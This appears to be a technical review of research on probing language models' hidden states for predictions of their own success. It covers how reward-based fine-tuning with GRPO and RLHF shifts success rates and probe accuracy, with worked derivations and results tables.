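In this example, the model succeeds more often when it retries a wrong draft than when it keeps one, so GRPO makes retrying after a wrong draft more likely. The update affects every layer that influenced the decision to retry. It might reuse an existing signal by strengthening the link between that signal and the decision. It might also make the signal more accurate, or build one where none existed. All three changes would increase the reward, and the loss influences which one occurs only through how easily the weights can change.

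This indirect pressure is probably weaker at the last token of the prompt. A forecast of failure is useful there only if it changes how the model answers, for example by making it choose another method or write a longer solution. A 0/1 reward for correctness gives no credit for declining to answer or expressing doubt. Even in the middle of a solution, the model only has to predict whether retrying is better than continuing, which doesn't require knowing its exact chance of success.

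Liu and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding correct answers can be too weak a pressure to teach a model to assess its own work in writing. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 mathematics problems. One version was rewarded only for its solutions, and the other was also rewarded for scoring its own solutions correctly. The 1.5-billion-parameter models scored their own solutions correctly 26.8% of the time with the solution reward alone and 74.5% of the time with both rewards.

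The score had three possible values (correct, wrong, or not in the required format), so the chance level is not 50%. The outcome-only run also trained a critic to predict reward, but its policy was still poor at judging solutions. This test measured only what the models wrote, and their hidden states may have contained more information about correctness than their written scores did.

### How success rates would shift in an ideal case

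A simple calculation gives a reference point for how much a success prediction should change. Take one question, and let π₀(y) and π(y) be the probabilities that the starting model and the tuned model write the complete answer *y*. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The best possible policy is

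π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so that choice gives the maximum.

With a 0/1 reward, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β)/Z and that of every wrong answer by 1/Z. *Z* cancels when one total is divided by the other, so the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(1/β). The same factor applies at every prefix, meaning any partly written answer, because the same multipliers apply to all the complete answers that begin with it. Writing logit(p) for log(p/(1 − p)), this becomes:

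logit(p after) = logit(p before) + 1/β

With β = 0.5, the odds of success grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.39. A success rate of 0.1 becomes about 0.45, 0.5 becomes 0.88, and 0.9 becomes 0.985. Once easy questions approach 100%, hard ones gain the most percentage points, but the order of the questions by success rate stays the same.

A logistic probe estimates logit(p) as w·h + b. If the hidden states did not change and the probe was accurate before tuning, adding 1/β (2 in the example) to the intercept b would be enough to make it accurate afterwards. Without that correction, the probe would underestimate every success rate but still rank the questions correctly.

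Its AUROC could still change when the labels change, as it did for the easy and hard questions in the worked example. If the three success rates are equally common, the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.84.

### Why real training departs from the ideal

GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the shift. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the corresponding formula for GRPO without clipping. In each round, the policy's log-odds of success end up above the starting model's by

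1 / (β·√(p(1 − p) + ε))

where *p* is the success rate at the start of the round and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Questions with success rates near 0 or 1 shift more than those near 0.5. With β = 0.5, a first round that reached its optimum would raise a success rate of 0.1 to 0.989 but a success rate of 0.5 to only 0.982. The harder question would overtake the easier one, and an old probe with a new intercept would rank them in the wrong order. Further rounds would bring both success rates close to 1.

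Mroueh also proved that if a model starts with some successes and some failures, and its success rate settles at a fixed value over the rounds, that value is higher than the starting rate. If the model has no chance of answering a question correctly, its success rate on that question stays at zero.

Real training runs usually stop long before the optimum. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with β = 0.1, then estimated its success rate on 1,319 test questions from 50 answers to each. The average rose from 21% to 37.5%. Under the simple formula, even a question that started at 1% would reach 99.6%. Among a few randomly chosen questions, some quickly reached 100% and others fluctuated, while those with no successes at the start barely changed. The formula describes training questions, so it applies only loosely to test questions, but the gap between the formula and the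 measured results is still very large.

*DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, for which the simple formula gives a log-odds shift of 25. Average accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, a log-odds shift of about 0.2. The comparison is rough because that run used normalised scores from a reward model.

Some developers leave out the penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Setting β to zero makes the predicted shift infinite, so the formula can't be used to predict where a run of limited length will end. The endpoint depends on the number of updates, the learning rate and the clipping.

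The derivation also assumes that training can change the answers to each question independently. Real models use the same weights for every question, so an update that helps with one problem may help or hurt with another. The update also changes the layers that compute the hidden states, so the states will probably change too. Different questions will shift by different amounts, so their ranking may change even if tuning has not improved the success signal.

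### What a policy reveals about value

Since a good policy chooses tokens that lead to success, it might seem that it must contain an estimate of value. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the exact relationship for the ideal policy with a KL penalty. If *a* is the next token after the text *s*, then:

β·log(π*(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) = r + V*(next) − V*(s)

With a 0/1 outcome reward, *r* is zero until the last token. V* is the "soft" value, which is the expected reward minus the cost of diverging from the starting model. It equals β·log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)), where *p* is the starting model's chance of success from that point. For β = 0.5:

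| Starting model's success | Ideal policy's success | Soft value V* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.95 |

If a token raises the starting model's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, V* rises by about 0.24. The tuned model then chooses that token about 1.6 times as often as the starting model did.

These probabilities depend only on differences between values. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to take either of two next steps on each of two questions. The steps have soft values of 0.2 and 0.4 on one question, and 0.6 and 0.8 on the other. Both differences are 0.2, so the ideal policy chooses the better step 60% of the time on both questions, and we can't tell from these probabilities which question is harder.

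V* at the prompt equals the final reward minus β times the log ratio for the whole answer, so its level can be recovered from a complete answer. But this requires knowing whether the answer is correct, which is what a success probe is supposed to predict.

Rafailov and colleagues show that a policy's token probabilities can still help distinguish false details from correct ones. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they replaced the salary and job level in a correct summary with false ones, and the log ratios changed mainly at those two errors. This was a qualitative test of a few examples, and it measured token probabilities, not hidden states.

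Their paper also shows that any language model, even an untrained one, is the optimal policy for some reward function. This result is therefore not evidence that a model represents its chance of solving a mathematics problem. Adding the same number to all of a model's output scores changes the implied values but leaves its token probabilities unchanged. Xu and colleagues describe the relationship between policy and value as motivation for looking for value in hidden states, not as proof.

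### What each hypothesis predicts

The loss functions give the clearest reason to expect tuning to create or sharpen a success signal when the critic shares layers with the policy. With GRPO or a separate critic, the simplest expectation is that the model learns to act on success information it already has, since doing so can increase its reward. Tuning could still sharpen the signal in these cases, but the effect should be stronger in the middle of a solution, where the model can check or retry, than at the last token of the prompt.

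With the same labels and text, a new probe should score higher after tuning if tuning creates or sharpens the signal, and about the same if the model reuses an existing signal. The table shows where the signal should be in each case and how well the old probe should perform.

| Hypothesis | Location of the signal | Transfer of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Appears in layers where no probe worked before | Fails, because there was no signal to fit |
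| Sharpen | Stays in the same layers, spreads or moves | Works if the signal keeps its direction, but may fall behind a new probe |
| Reuse | Stays in the same layers, while later layers use it differently | Still ranks questions well, but may need a new intercept |

Researchers should test the old probe's ranking before judging its probabilities. If the ranking holds but the predicted success rates are all too low, the model may simply have become more successful, as in the ideal case. If the ranking fails on the new labels, researchers can test the same scores against the old labels. Good performance there would suggest that tuning changed which questions the model is more likely to answer correctly, while failure on both sets would suggest that tuning moved or weakened the signal.

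## How much is already readable after pretraining, and what do instruction tuning and RLHF add?

If a probe can predict success from a base model's hidden states, tuning didn't create that signal. Few studies have cleanly tested whether a probe can do this. In some of the best-known ones, researchers trained the model's weights along with the probe, or used models that had already had some tuning.

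### Success predictions in pretrained models

An early test from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), used four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Apart from one short experiment with RLHF, it covered only pretrained models.

The simplest method did not change the model's weights. The model answered a question, and a second prompt then gave it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true. The probability that the model assigned to "true" was its estimate of correctness. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. The estimates were reasonably calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, most estimates were close to 50%. A pretrained model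 can therefore grade its own written answers, but its estimates depend heavily on the prompt.

Predicting success before the model answers took more work. For each trivia question, Kadavath and colleagues estimated the value at the prompt from 30 sampled answers. They then added an output head that turns the state at the last token of the question into a probability called P(IK), for "I know". They trained both this head and the rest of the model on labels from those 30 answers. The table shows the AUROC for the largest model.

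| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

These results show that a pretrained model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the prediction was readable beforehand, because the training could have created it. The transfer from trivia to arithmetic is the best hint that a general signal of success already existed, since the head was not trained on arithmetic labels.

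Kadavath and colleagues also noted that the head might learn how hard a question is in general, instead of whether this particular model can answer it. To check, they took two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's. Swapping the training labels between the models had a small effect, which suggests that much of the prediction was about how hard the question was. *Masked by Consensus* uses a later version of this swap.

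Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, came closer to a true probe of a pretrained model because they kept the weights fixed. They recorded hidden states at the end of the question, before the model answered. To find the probe's direction, they subtracted the average state before wrong answers from the average state before correct ones. They then scored each question by how far its hidden state lay along that direction. They fitted the direction on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects.

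Five of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested have "Instruct" or "Distill" in their names, so they had been through tuning. The sixth, listed as Llama 3.1 8B, may be the base version, since Meta publishes the tuned version as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the researchers don't describe it as a base model. Its AUROCs are below, along with those of two baselines, a classifier that uses only the question's text and the confidence the model states when asked.

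| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.502 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.499 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.500 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.623 |
| Olympic medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.540 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the probe, so the probe's 0.804 alone isn't evidence that it uses information beyond the question. The transfer results are better evidence, because the probe beat the text classifier by 0.06 to 0.33 on four of the five new subjects. The model's stated confidence was near chance on most subjects, even where the probe worked well. If this is the base model, it has a general signal about factual success that its stated confidence doesn't yet reflect. Poor stated confidence doesn't prove that it is a base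 model, though, because the tuned Ministral 8B Instruct's stated confidence was also near chance on most of these sets.

On GSM8K, none of the methods worked well for any of the six models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that success at facts and success at mathematical reasoning may lie along different directions. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier using a direction fitted on GSM8K itself reached an accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the trivia direction, so there was some signal that the trivia direction missed. The model solved only 13.3% of these problems, which means that always predicting failure would be right 87% of the time. The reported accuracies are therefore probably averages of the accuracy on correct answers and the accuracy on wrong ones. The trivia direction transferred very well to simple arithmetic, so the division can't simply be between facts and numbers.

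Results were weaker for a checkpoint that certainly comes from pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted probes on OLMo-3 checkpoints to predict how the model would do on benchmark tasks. On one pretraining checkpoint, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.581 over six datasets, ranging from 0.471 to 0.731. The paper used the linear probe as a simple baseline for more powerful, non-linear ones. The low average AUROC may mean that the signal is weak in this checkpoint, or that a linear probe can't decode it well.

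Pretraining can also greatly improve a signal before any tuning starts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted probes for truth on several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3. With a million labels, the probe's error on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage. It was 0.105 at the end of the second stage and 0.111 in the released base model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the error fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072 in the released base model.

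The later part of that improvement may not come from ordinary text, because the last phases of OLMo-3's pretraining include instruction data and reasoning traces. Truth is also a different target from the model's own success, so a probe could decode one accurately and the other poorly.

### Problem difficulty in 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell made the widest comparison of base and tuned models. They fitted probes on 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The probes were trained to predict how difficult a problem was, not whether the model would solve it.

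Lugoloobi and Russell took their problems and labels from three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection of problems from several sources with difficulty scores. The scores for AMC (competition mathematics) and Codeforces (programming contest problems) are based on human results, while those for GSM8K (school mathematics) are based on the results of language models.

For each of the two mathematics parts, they drew 500 problems at random. They put each problem into the model's default chat template and recorded the hidden state at every layer for each token the template adds after the problem. They fitted a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and token, using five-fold cross-validation, with 80% of the problems for fitting and 20% for testing in each fold. The score was the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, averaged over the folds.

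For each model, Lugoloobi and Russell reported results from the layer and token with the best average score. A large model has hundreds of these combinations, so the best score will partly reflect luck, and the reported correlations are probably a little too high. This bias matters less when comparing a base model with its own tuned version, because both have the same number of layers.

Human-rated difficulty was easiest to decode for AMC mathematics problems, with a top correlation of 0.884 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The top correlations for Codeforces and GSM8K were 0.811 and 0.580, both in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The gap between AMC and GSM8K could come from the source of the labels, as Lugoloobi and Russell think, but the problems differ too. GSM8K problems may be more alike in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank.

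Probes worked slightly better on larger models. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the formula 1 − ρ = C·N^−α, where ρ is the correlation and N is the number of parameters. The exponent α was 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. Making a model ten times larger would therefore shrink the gap between ρ and a perfect correlation by about 14% on Codeforces, 10% on AMC and 4% on GSM8K. The trend is loose, however. Even for AMC, model size accounted for only 40% of the variation in the fit, and for GsM8K it accounted for 12%.

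The best token to probe depended on the subject. For Codeforces, half of the best probes used the last token, and all used one of the last five. For the mathematics problems, the best tokens were spread over the last sixteen.

Lugoloobi and Russell also tested whether the difficulty direction affects what a model writes. They shifted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that they also trained with GRPO, along this direction while the model worked on 500 mathematics problems. Shifting towards "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, with the largest gains from the strongest shift. Shifting towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy, though a small shift helped on hard problems.

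Shifting the model along a direction that was present before reinforcement learning can change how well it does. It's less clear that this works by changing an estimate of difficulty. In one example, the unshifted model repeated a fragment of a word until it ran out of space, while the shifted model wrote a short solution with some code and got the right answer. Across most problems, the strongest shift towards "easy" made answers shorter and increased the amount of code. The shift may therefore help mainly by stopping the model from getting stuck in loops. Comparing it with a random shift of the same size would help tell these explanations apart.

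### Base models and their tuned versions

Lugoloobi and Russell published a score for every model, so we can match base models with their post-trained versions. The table shows five of these pairs, with the Spearman correlation for human-rated difficulty.

| Model | AMC, base | AMC, tuned | Codeforces, base | Codeforces, tuned | Codeforces change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.624 | 0.757 | +0.133 |
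| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.649 | 0.811 | +0.162 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.585 | 0.695 | +0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.543 | 0.720 | +0.177 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.578 | 0.692 | +0.114 |

Tuning hardly changed the result for mathematics. The largest gain was 0.018, in Qwen3-8B. A rough standard error for a correlation is (1 − ρ²)/√n, which is about 0.012 for a correlation of 0.86 on 500 problems, so gains this small could be due to chance. For this target, a linear probe can read nearly as much after pretraining as it can after tuning.

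Coding difficulty was also readable in the base models, but tuning made it much easier to read. Tuning had a larger effect than size, since the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.757 and the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 0.649. If the Codeforces set also had 500 problems, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.035 or slightly less, so gains of 0.11 or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

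These five pairs show larger gains than some others in the same study. In the Qwen2.5 family, the Codeforces correlation changed by the following amounts:

| Qwen2.5 size | Codeforces, base | Codeforces, tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.572 | 0.612 | +0.040 |
| 3B | 0.587 | 0.612 | +0.025 |
| 7B | 0.561 | 0.629 | +0.068 |
| 14B | 0.630 | 0.616 | −0.014 |
| 32B | 0.592 | 0.720 | +0.128 |
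| 72B | 0.646 | 0.698 | +0.052 |

The average gain here is 0.05, and the 14B model got slightly worse. By contrast, the two small Llama-3.2 models gained 0.106 and 0.147. The effect of tuning therefore depends on the model family, and perhaps on how each company trains its models.

For GSM8K, where the labels come from other language models, the correlation rose by 0.05 to 0.07 in three of the first five pairs and fell slightly in the other two.

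### Can RLHF take the credit?

Because the difficulty labels are the same before and after tuning, they can't explain a change in the score. But several other problems remain.

Probe scores can change differently depending on whether the target is human difficulty or the model's own success rate. A gain in predicting Codeforces difficulty therefore doesn't establish a gain in predicting success, and the flat result for mathematics doesn't rule one out.

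The unfamiliar chat template may also put base models at a disadvantage. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base models' states at the template's tokens contained almost as much information about mathematics difficulty as the tuned models' states did. But the coding prompts were different, with a problem statement, notes, input and output descriptions, sample cases and formatting rules. A tuned model may be better at combining information from a long prompt at the point where its answer starts. In that case the base model might contain the same information about difficulty at an earlier token, where Lugoloobi and Russell didn't fit a probe. Probing both models at the end of the problem statement, with and without the template, would test this.

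It is hard to credit RLHF with the gains, mainly because the scores come from the beginning and end of post-training and so mix the effects of its supervised, preference and reinforcement stages. One comparison within the study suggests that imitation alone, without reward, can produce a gain of similar size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained by imitation, scored 0.718 on Codeforces difficulty, 0.094 above its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The Instruct version gained 0.133 over the same base.

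More tuning doesn't always help. Lugoloobi and Russell compared the general Qwen2.5-Instruct models with models specialised for coding. OpenHands, a model tuned for software work, scored 0.04 higher than the general model on Codeforces difficulty at 7 billion parameters, but 0.05 lower at 32 billion.

Checkpoints saved between training stages give better evidence about where gains come from, though again for targets other than success. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed the four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B for information the model had to track from earlier in its prompt.

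| Checkpoint | Recall failures out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| After supervised tuning | 58 |
| After DPO | 49 |
| After RLVR | 48 |

Probe accuracy followed the same pattern, rising from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised tuning and then levelling off. The Spearman correlation between the probe's ranking of the options and the model's own ranking also rose, from 0.367 to 0.667. If success predictions behave the same way, most of the benefit of post-training would come from learning to follow instructions, before any training on preferences or rewards.

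Comparisons between stages call for caution. Each stage starts from the result of the one before, so later stages have less left to improve, and a probe at 0.953 has little room to rise. The stages also differ in both data and objective, and the paper notes that comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one objective.

The evidence about truth agrees with the Codeforces result. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* compared the base versions of OLMo-3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, with their supervised, preference-tuned and final versions. Post-training lowered the probe's error whether it was trained on few labels or many. This is evidence against the objection that tuning only makes the signal easier to find with little data, because the advantage should then have disappeared once the probe had enough labels.

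Tuning can also make information harder to read at some positions but not others. Laubrock compared base and post-trained models from six families, using probes for the authorship of a text. Results for probes over the text itself changed little with post-training. But newly fitted probes at the last position, where the model forms its answer, did worse after post-training in four of the six families on at least one collection of texts.

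These results fit a limited form of sharpening. Post-training often makes information about a prompt more readable near the start of the answer, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the target, the position and the model. These results don't tie any of the increases specifically to preference tuning.

### RLHF and calibration

The short RLHF experiment by Kadavath and colleagues is one of the few that directly compare pretrained models with RLHF versions of the same models. It measured the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, not the models' hidden states.

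Large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration generally improved with model size and with examples in the prompt. It got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, and even the largest model was biased against choosing it.

Versions trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different sets of questions. This temperature means dividing the model's output scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities.

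With two options, this correction divides the log-odds by 2.5. Suppose the tuned model gives its preferred option a probability of 95%. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and dividing by 2.5 gives 1.18, which corresponds to a probability of 76%. A probability of 99% becomes 86%. The correction keeps answers in the same order of probability, so it would leave the AUROC on two-option questions unchanged.

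This suggests that RLHF mostly exaggerated the model's confidence without losing the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues expected some exaggeration, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on the behaviour that receives the most reward. They noted that in earlier work on gender bias, an RLHF model had similarly behaved like the plain language model at a lower temperature.

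When success predictions are compared before and after RLHF, the tuned model could seem to have lost its ability to predict what it can answer when its probabilities just need rescaling. The experiment by Kadavath and colleagues can't show whether the hidden states changed. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change couldn't repair.

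### Does RLHF add a prediction of reward?

RLHF trains a model to earn a high score from a reward model, so the most direct question is whether that score can be predicted from the trained model's hidden states. Even if it can, it might have been predictable after pretraining alone.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model. They prove that this reward model is equivalent to a reward function learned by offline inverse reinforcement learning. This method infers a reward that would explain a fixed record of behaviour. Here the behaviour is the training text, so the reward favours the kind of continuation that appears in that text.

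The claim applies to supervised fine-tuned models as well as base models, because both are trained to predict the next token. It also doesn't show that a probe could find the reward, because a reward implied by a model's behaviour needn't appear as a forecast in its hidden states. The same limit applies to Rafailov and colleagues' result.

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked inside models after preference training. In their first experiment, they used PPO to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive. Each text's reward was the sum of its words' ratings, divided by five and kept within fixed limits.

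To find out what the tuned models had learned about this reward, Marks and colleagues took these steps:

1. They picked the five layers whose weights had changed the most during tuning.
2. For each of those layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a small number of features that are easier to interpret.
3. They made sets of three matching sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".
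4. They measured how far the features for "great" and "awful" were from those for "okay", and counted the distance as positive for "great" and negative for "awful".
5. They trained a linear probe to predict this signed distance from the features, then compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

The predictions correlated weakly with the real ratings. Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that the probe orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, was 0.093 for the largest model, 0.042 for the smallest and 0.023 for the third. Only the largest model's result was statistically significant, and its probe ordered about 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, classifying 76% to 92% of them correctly.

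Marks and colleagues got much higher scores for models tuned with DPO. They tuned four models to prefer helpful and harmless answers and, separately, to prefer toxic ones. Probes then classified texts as positive or negative for the training goal with at least 99.8% accuracy.

That number is hard to interpret without running the same probe on the untuned model. The positive and negative texts differ in how toxic or dangerous they are, and a model could have learned to represent those differences in pretraining. Toxic texts were the negative examples in the helpful and harmless task and the positive examples in the toxic task, so a probe could succeed on both by detecting toxicity. One of the four models, Gemma-2b-it, had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment.

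For the film reviews, the main comparison was with a linear probe that had random weights. This shows whether the probe learned anything from its training, but not whether RLHF added anything to the model. The choice of layers doesn't show this either, because a layer whose weights changed a lot may have contained the same information before RLHF.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the features affected behaviour. After GPT-4 had described the features and picked out those related to the training goal, the researchers set those features to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one film-review model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and it stayed at 1.43 in the third. Two of the models therefore used these features to earn reward, at least to a small extent. The features may have come from pretraining.

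These experiments don't provide a matched comparison of reward predictions before and after RLHF. The probes also estimate the reward for existing text, not the value (the expected future reward).

A matched test would use one fixed reward model to compare two checkpoints, taken just before and just after the reinforcement stage of RLHF. Each checkpoint would write several answers to every prompt, and the reward model would score them. Probes trained on each checkpoint's activations at the last prompt token would then predict the average score for each prompt, both for that checkpoint's answers and for the other's. If the earlier checkpoint's activations predicted the tuned model's scores as well as the tuned model's own activations did, RLHF would have changed the answers without making the activations better at predicting their reward.

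## What happens to probe accuracy during training on verifiable rewards?

In the few runs of training on verifiable rewards that researchers have probed, probe accuracy rose, held steady or fell, depending on what the probe predicted and which tokens it read. The most direct evidence comes from a small study of arithmetic puzzles, which tested probes for the correctness of a model's own answers before and after one training run. Other studies probed for something related to success, such as problem difficulty, or repeatedly refitted the probe as the model changed.

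### A GRPO run with probes at every checkpoint

Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. They used 8,890 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, after removing the easiest ones. They saved a checkpoint at every step and tested each one on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems. The model's accuracy rose from 64.7% before training to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

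At every checkpoint, they fitted new linear probes for two sets of difficulty labels, one from human results on AMC competition problems and the other from language models' results on GSM8K school problems. They used the same method as in their comparison of 60 models, so the scores are Spearman correlations between the probes' predictions and labels that stay fixed during training.

Probes for human-rated difficulty held steady or improved, with the clearest gains in the middle layers. They had little room to improve, because the best probe on the base model already had a correlation of 0.824. Probes for model-derived difficulty got worse across most layers, losing up to half their score in early and middle layers.

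Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that GRPO amplifies a stable human signal and overwrites a noisy one. But the two sets of labels come from different problems. AMC problems are close to the competition mathematics that the model trained on, while GSM8K problems are much easier. As the model improves, it may process most GSM8K problems similarly, which would weaken any difficulty signal for them, whatever its source. Labeling the same problems both ways would distinguish these explanations.

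It's also unclear how general the decline is. In the 60-model comparison, the developers' tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.464 for GSM8K difficulty, slightly above the base model's 0.454. These scores come from the best layer and token, so scores elsewhere in the network could still have fallen. Lugoloobi and Russell ran GRPO with only one random seed because of memory limits, and a second run might show a different pattern. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but tracked probes only for the Qwen model.

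### Do probe scores and accuracy rise together?

Lugoloobi and Russell also tested whether checkpoints with stronger probes solved more problems. Accuracy and probe score could both change over training for unrelated reasons, so they first removed the trend in each by fitting a straight line against training step. They then compared the residuals, which are the differences between the measured values and the fitted lines. A checkpoint with two positive residuals has both higher accuracy and a higher probe score than expected for its training step.

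Checkpoints with unusually strong probes for human-rated difficulty tended to be unusually accurate (β = +6.66, p < 0.001), while those with unusually strong probes for model-derived difficulty tended to be less accurate (β = −0.63, p = 0.022). Here β is the slope between the residuals.

A straight line removes only a straight trend, however. Accuracy often rises quickly at the start of training and then levels off. Here is an invented example with five evenly spaced checkpoints, where the probe score follows a curve of the same shape:

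| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Straight-line fit | Accuracy residual | Probe score | Probe residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 67.0% | −3.0 | 0.820 | −0.0030 |
| 2 | 72% | 69.8% | +2.2 | 0.828 | +0.0022 |
| 3 | 75% | 72.6% | +2.4 | 0.831 | +0.0024 |
| 4 | 76% | 75.4% | +0.6 | 0.832 | +0.0006 |
| 5 | 76% | 78.2% | −2.2 | 0.832 | −0.0022 |

The residuals correlate perfectly, even though the two curves may share only a fast start. If the probe score had fallen along the same curve, the correlation would have been perfectly negative. Accuracy in the real run peaked well before the end, so a straight line probably fits it poorly too. The two values of β may therefore reflect little more than the fact that one kind of probe improved during training while the other got worse.

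The p-values are probably too small as well, because neighbouring checkpoints in a run differ by a single update and so provide much less evidence than the same number of independent checkpoints would.

### Probing a model's own success on arithmetic puzzles

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) tests whether a probe can predict the correctness of the model's own answer, which GRPO studies of difficulty do not measure. The paper is a Stanford course project report and has not been peer reviewed. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each once. For example, given 97, 46 and 11 and a target of 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11.

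Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a Qwen2.5-0.5B checkpoint that had already had supervised tuning on Countdown, so their comparison can't show what could be decoded from the base model. They trained the checkpoint for 100 steps, using a program that gave a reward of 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong one in a readable format and 0 for anything else. Success on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

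Their algorithm was RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which is closely related to GRPO. It subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. With *G* answers, the result is *G*/(*G* − 1) times the difference from the full group average, which is the difference GRPO uses. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't then divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Neither algorithm trains a value network.

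The probes were tested on 500 newly generated problems, minus 94 that overlapped with the training set. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Hidden states were recorded at layer 16 in three kinds of position, and all answers to the same problem were kept in the same cross-validation fold.

| Position | AUROC before RL | AUROC after RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 | +0.076 |
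| Confidence words, such as "perfect" or "got it" | 0.887 | 0.852 | −0.035 |
| Random tokens in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.000 |

Probe accuracy improved only at the end of the reasoning. If training had made the hidden states generally better at representing success, accuracy at the random tokens should have improved too. The drop at confidence words is harder to interpret, because reinforcement learning can change when the model writes such words, so they may have appeared in quite different situations before and after training.

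Probes with shuffled labels scored between 0.48 and 0.51, so the procedure doesn't seem to leak the answers. Random directions scored surprisingly high, up to 0.74, so the hidden states for right and wrong traces must differ along many directions, not just the probe's. By the end of the reasoning, the model may already have written a candidate equation and checked it. A classifier using only the written text would show how much of the probe's 0.980 depends on information in the hidden states.

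### Does the gain survive a comparison within one problem?

A probe's AUROC can rise because the model solves different problems than before, even if the representation has not improved. Yeung and Ramaswamy partly controlled for this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. The average AUROC within a problem rose from 0.882 to 0.927, so the probe detects more than the problem's difficulty.

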